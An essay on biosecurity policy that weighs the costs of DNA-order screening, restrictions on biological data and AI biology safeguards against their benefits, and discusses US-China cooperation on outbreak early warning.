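Most people who order DNA or ask an AI model about viruses are doing useful work, so every check falls mainly on them. Some checks are probably cheap. If suppliers wrongly flagged 1% of a million legitimate orders a year and spent two hours resolving each flag, they would need 20,000 hours, or about ten full-time employees. Experiments would also be delayed, but a rich country could easily afford this.

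Restrictions on data could do much more harm, and most of it would go unnoticed. Researchers use information about how viruses spread and cause disease to make vaccines, though some of it could also help an attacker. If a rule kept a graduate student from data that would have led to a better vaccine, nobody would know. Guerra contrasts biology with early nuclear research, where American officials treated information about weapons and reactors as secret from the moment it existed. Biologists work mostly to benefit society and have traditionally published what they find.

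Guerra told Axios that she would leave most data open, limit the most dangerous datasets to legitimate scientists, and have the government pay for large new collections of data for curing disease. This seems a reasonable compromise, although someone would have to decide who counts as legitimate. A small hospital in a poor country might find it much harder to prove its credentials than a university laboratory in a rich one, even though the hospital could be the first to see a new disease.

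AI safeguards have the same drawback. In the month that Anthropic was restricting the use of its best model for biology, it also announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. A company that withholds such abilities from the public also withholds them from many medical researchers, unless it builds a reliable way to give those researchers access.

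Sherwood-Randall and colleagues accept that regulation has compliance costs but deny that security and innovation conflict. They argue that a country would need the same laboratories, factories and AI systems in a pandemic that make it a leader in biotechnology. This argument is persuasive for vaccine factories, which are useful whatever happens, but less so for restrictions on data, since a rule that slows an attacker may also slow the people developing a treatment.

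### What one country can do alone

Several of RAND's defences would weaken if the United States acted alone, according to ScholarPeer. Guerra goes further and writes that neither access controls nor an early warning system will work if it covers only half the world. A country benefits from having its own masks, vaccines and emergency teams even if no other country has them, but early warning depends much more on other governments, because a disease that begins abroad may spread for weeks before the first case arrives. An outbreak that doubled every five days would grow 64-fold if a government kept quiet about it for 30 days.

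Guerra thinks cooperation with China is particularly important because of its progress in AI and biotechnology. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want formal talks with China on reducing biological risk, modelled on earlier dialogues about nuclear terrorism. They also want the United States to outcompete China in biotechnology and depend less on medicines from China. Talks and competition are compatible, since Washington and Moscow negotiated over nuclear weapons while competing in almost everything else.

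But defences against disease can alarm a rival. Chinese officials might see an American programme to produce vaccines very quickly and make the country independent of foreign medicine as preparation for an epidemic that the United States intended to start. American officials could draw the same conclusion from a similar Chinese programme. Both governments would then have a reason to hide their preparations, which can deter only if the other side sees them. If the two countries worked together openly on natural outbreaks, that suspicion would be harder to sustain, and each would see how quickly the other could respond.
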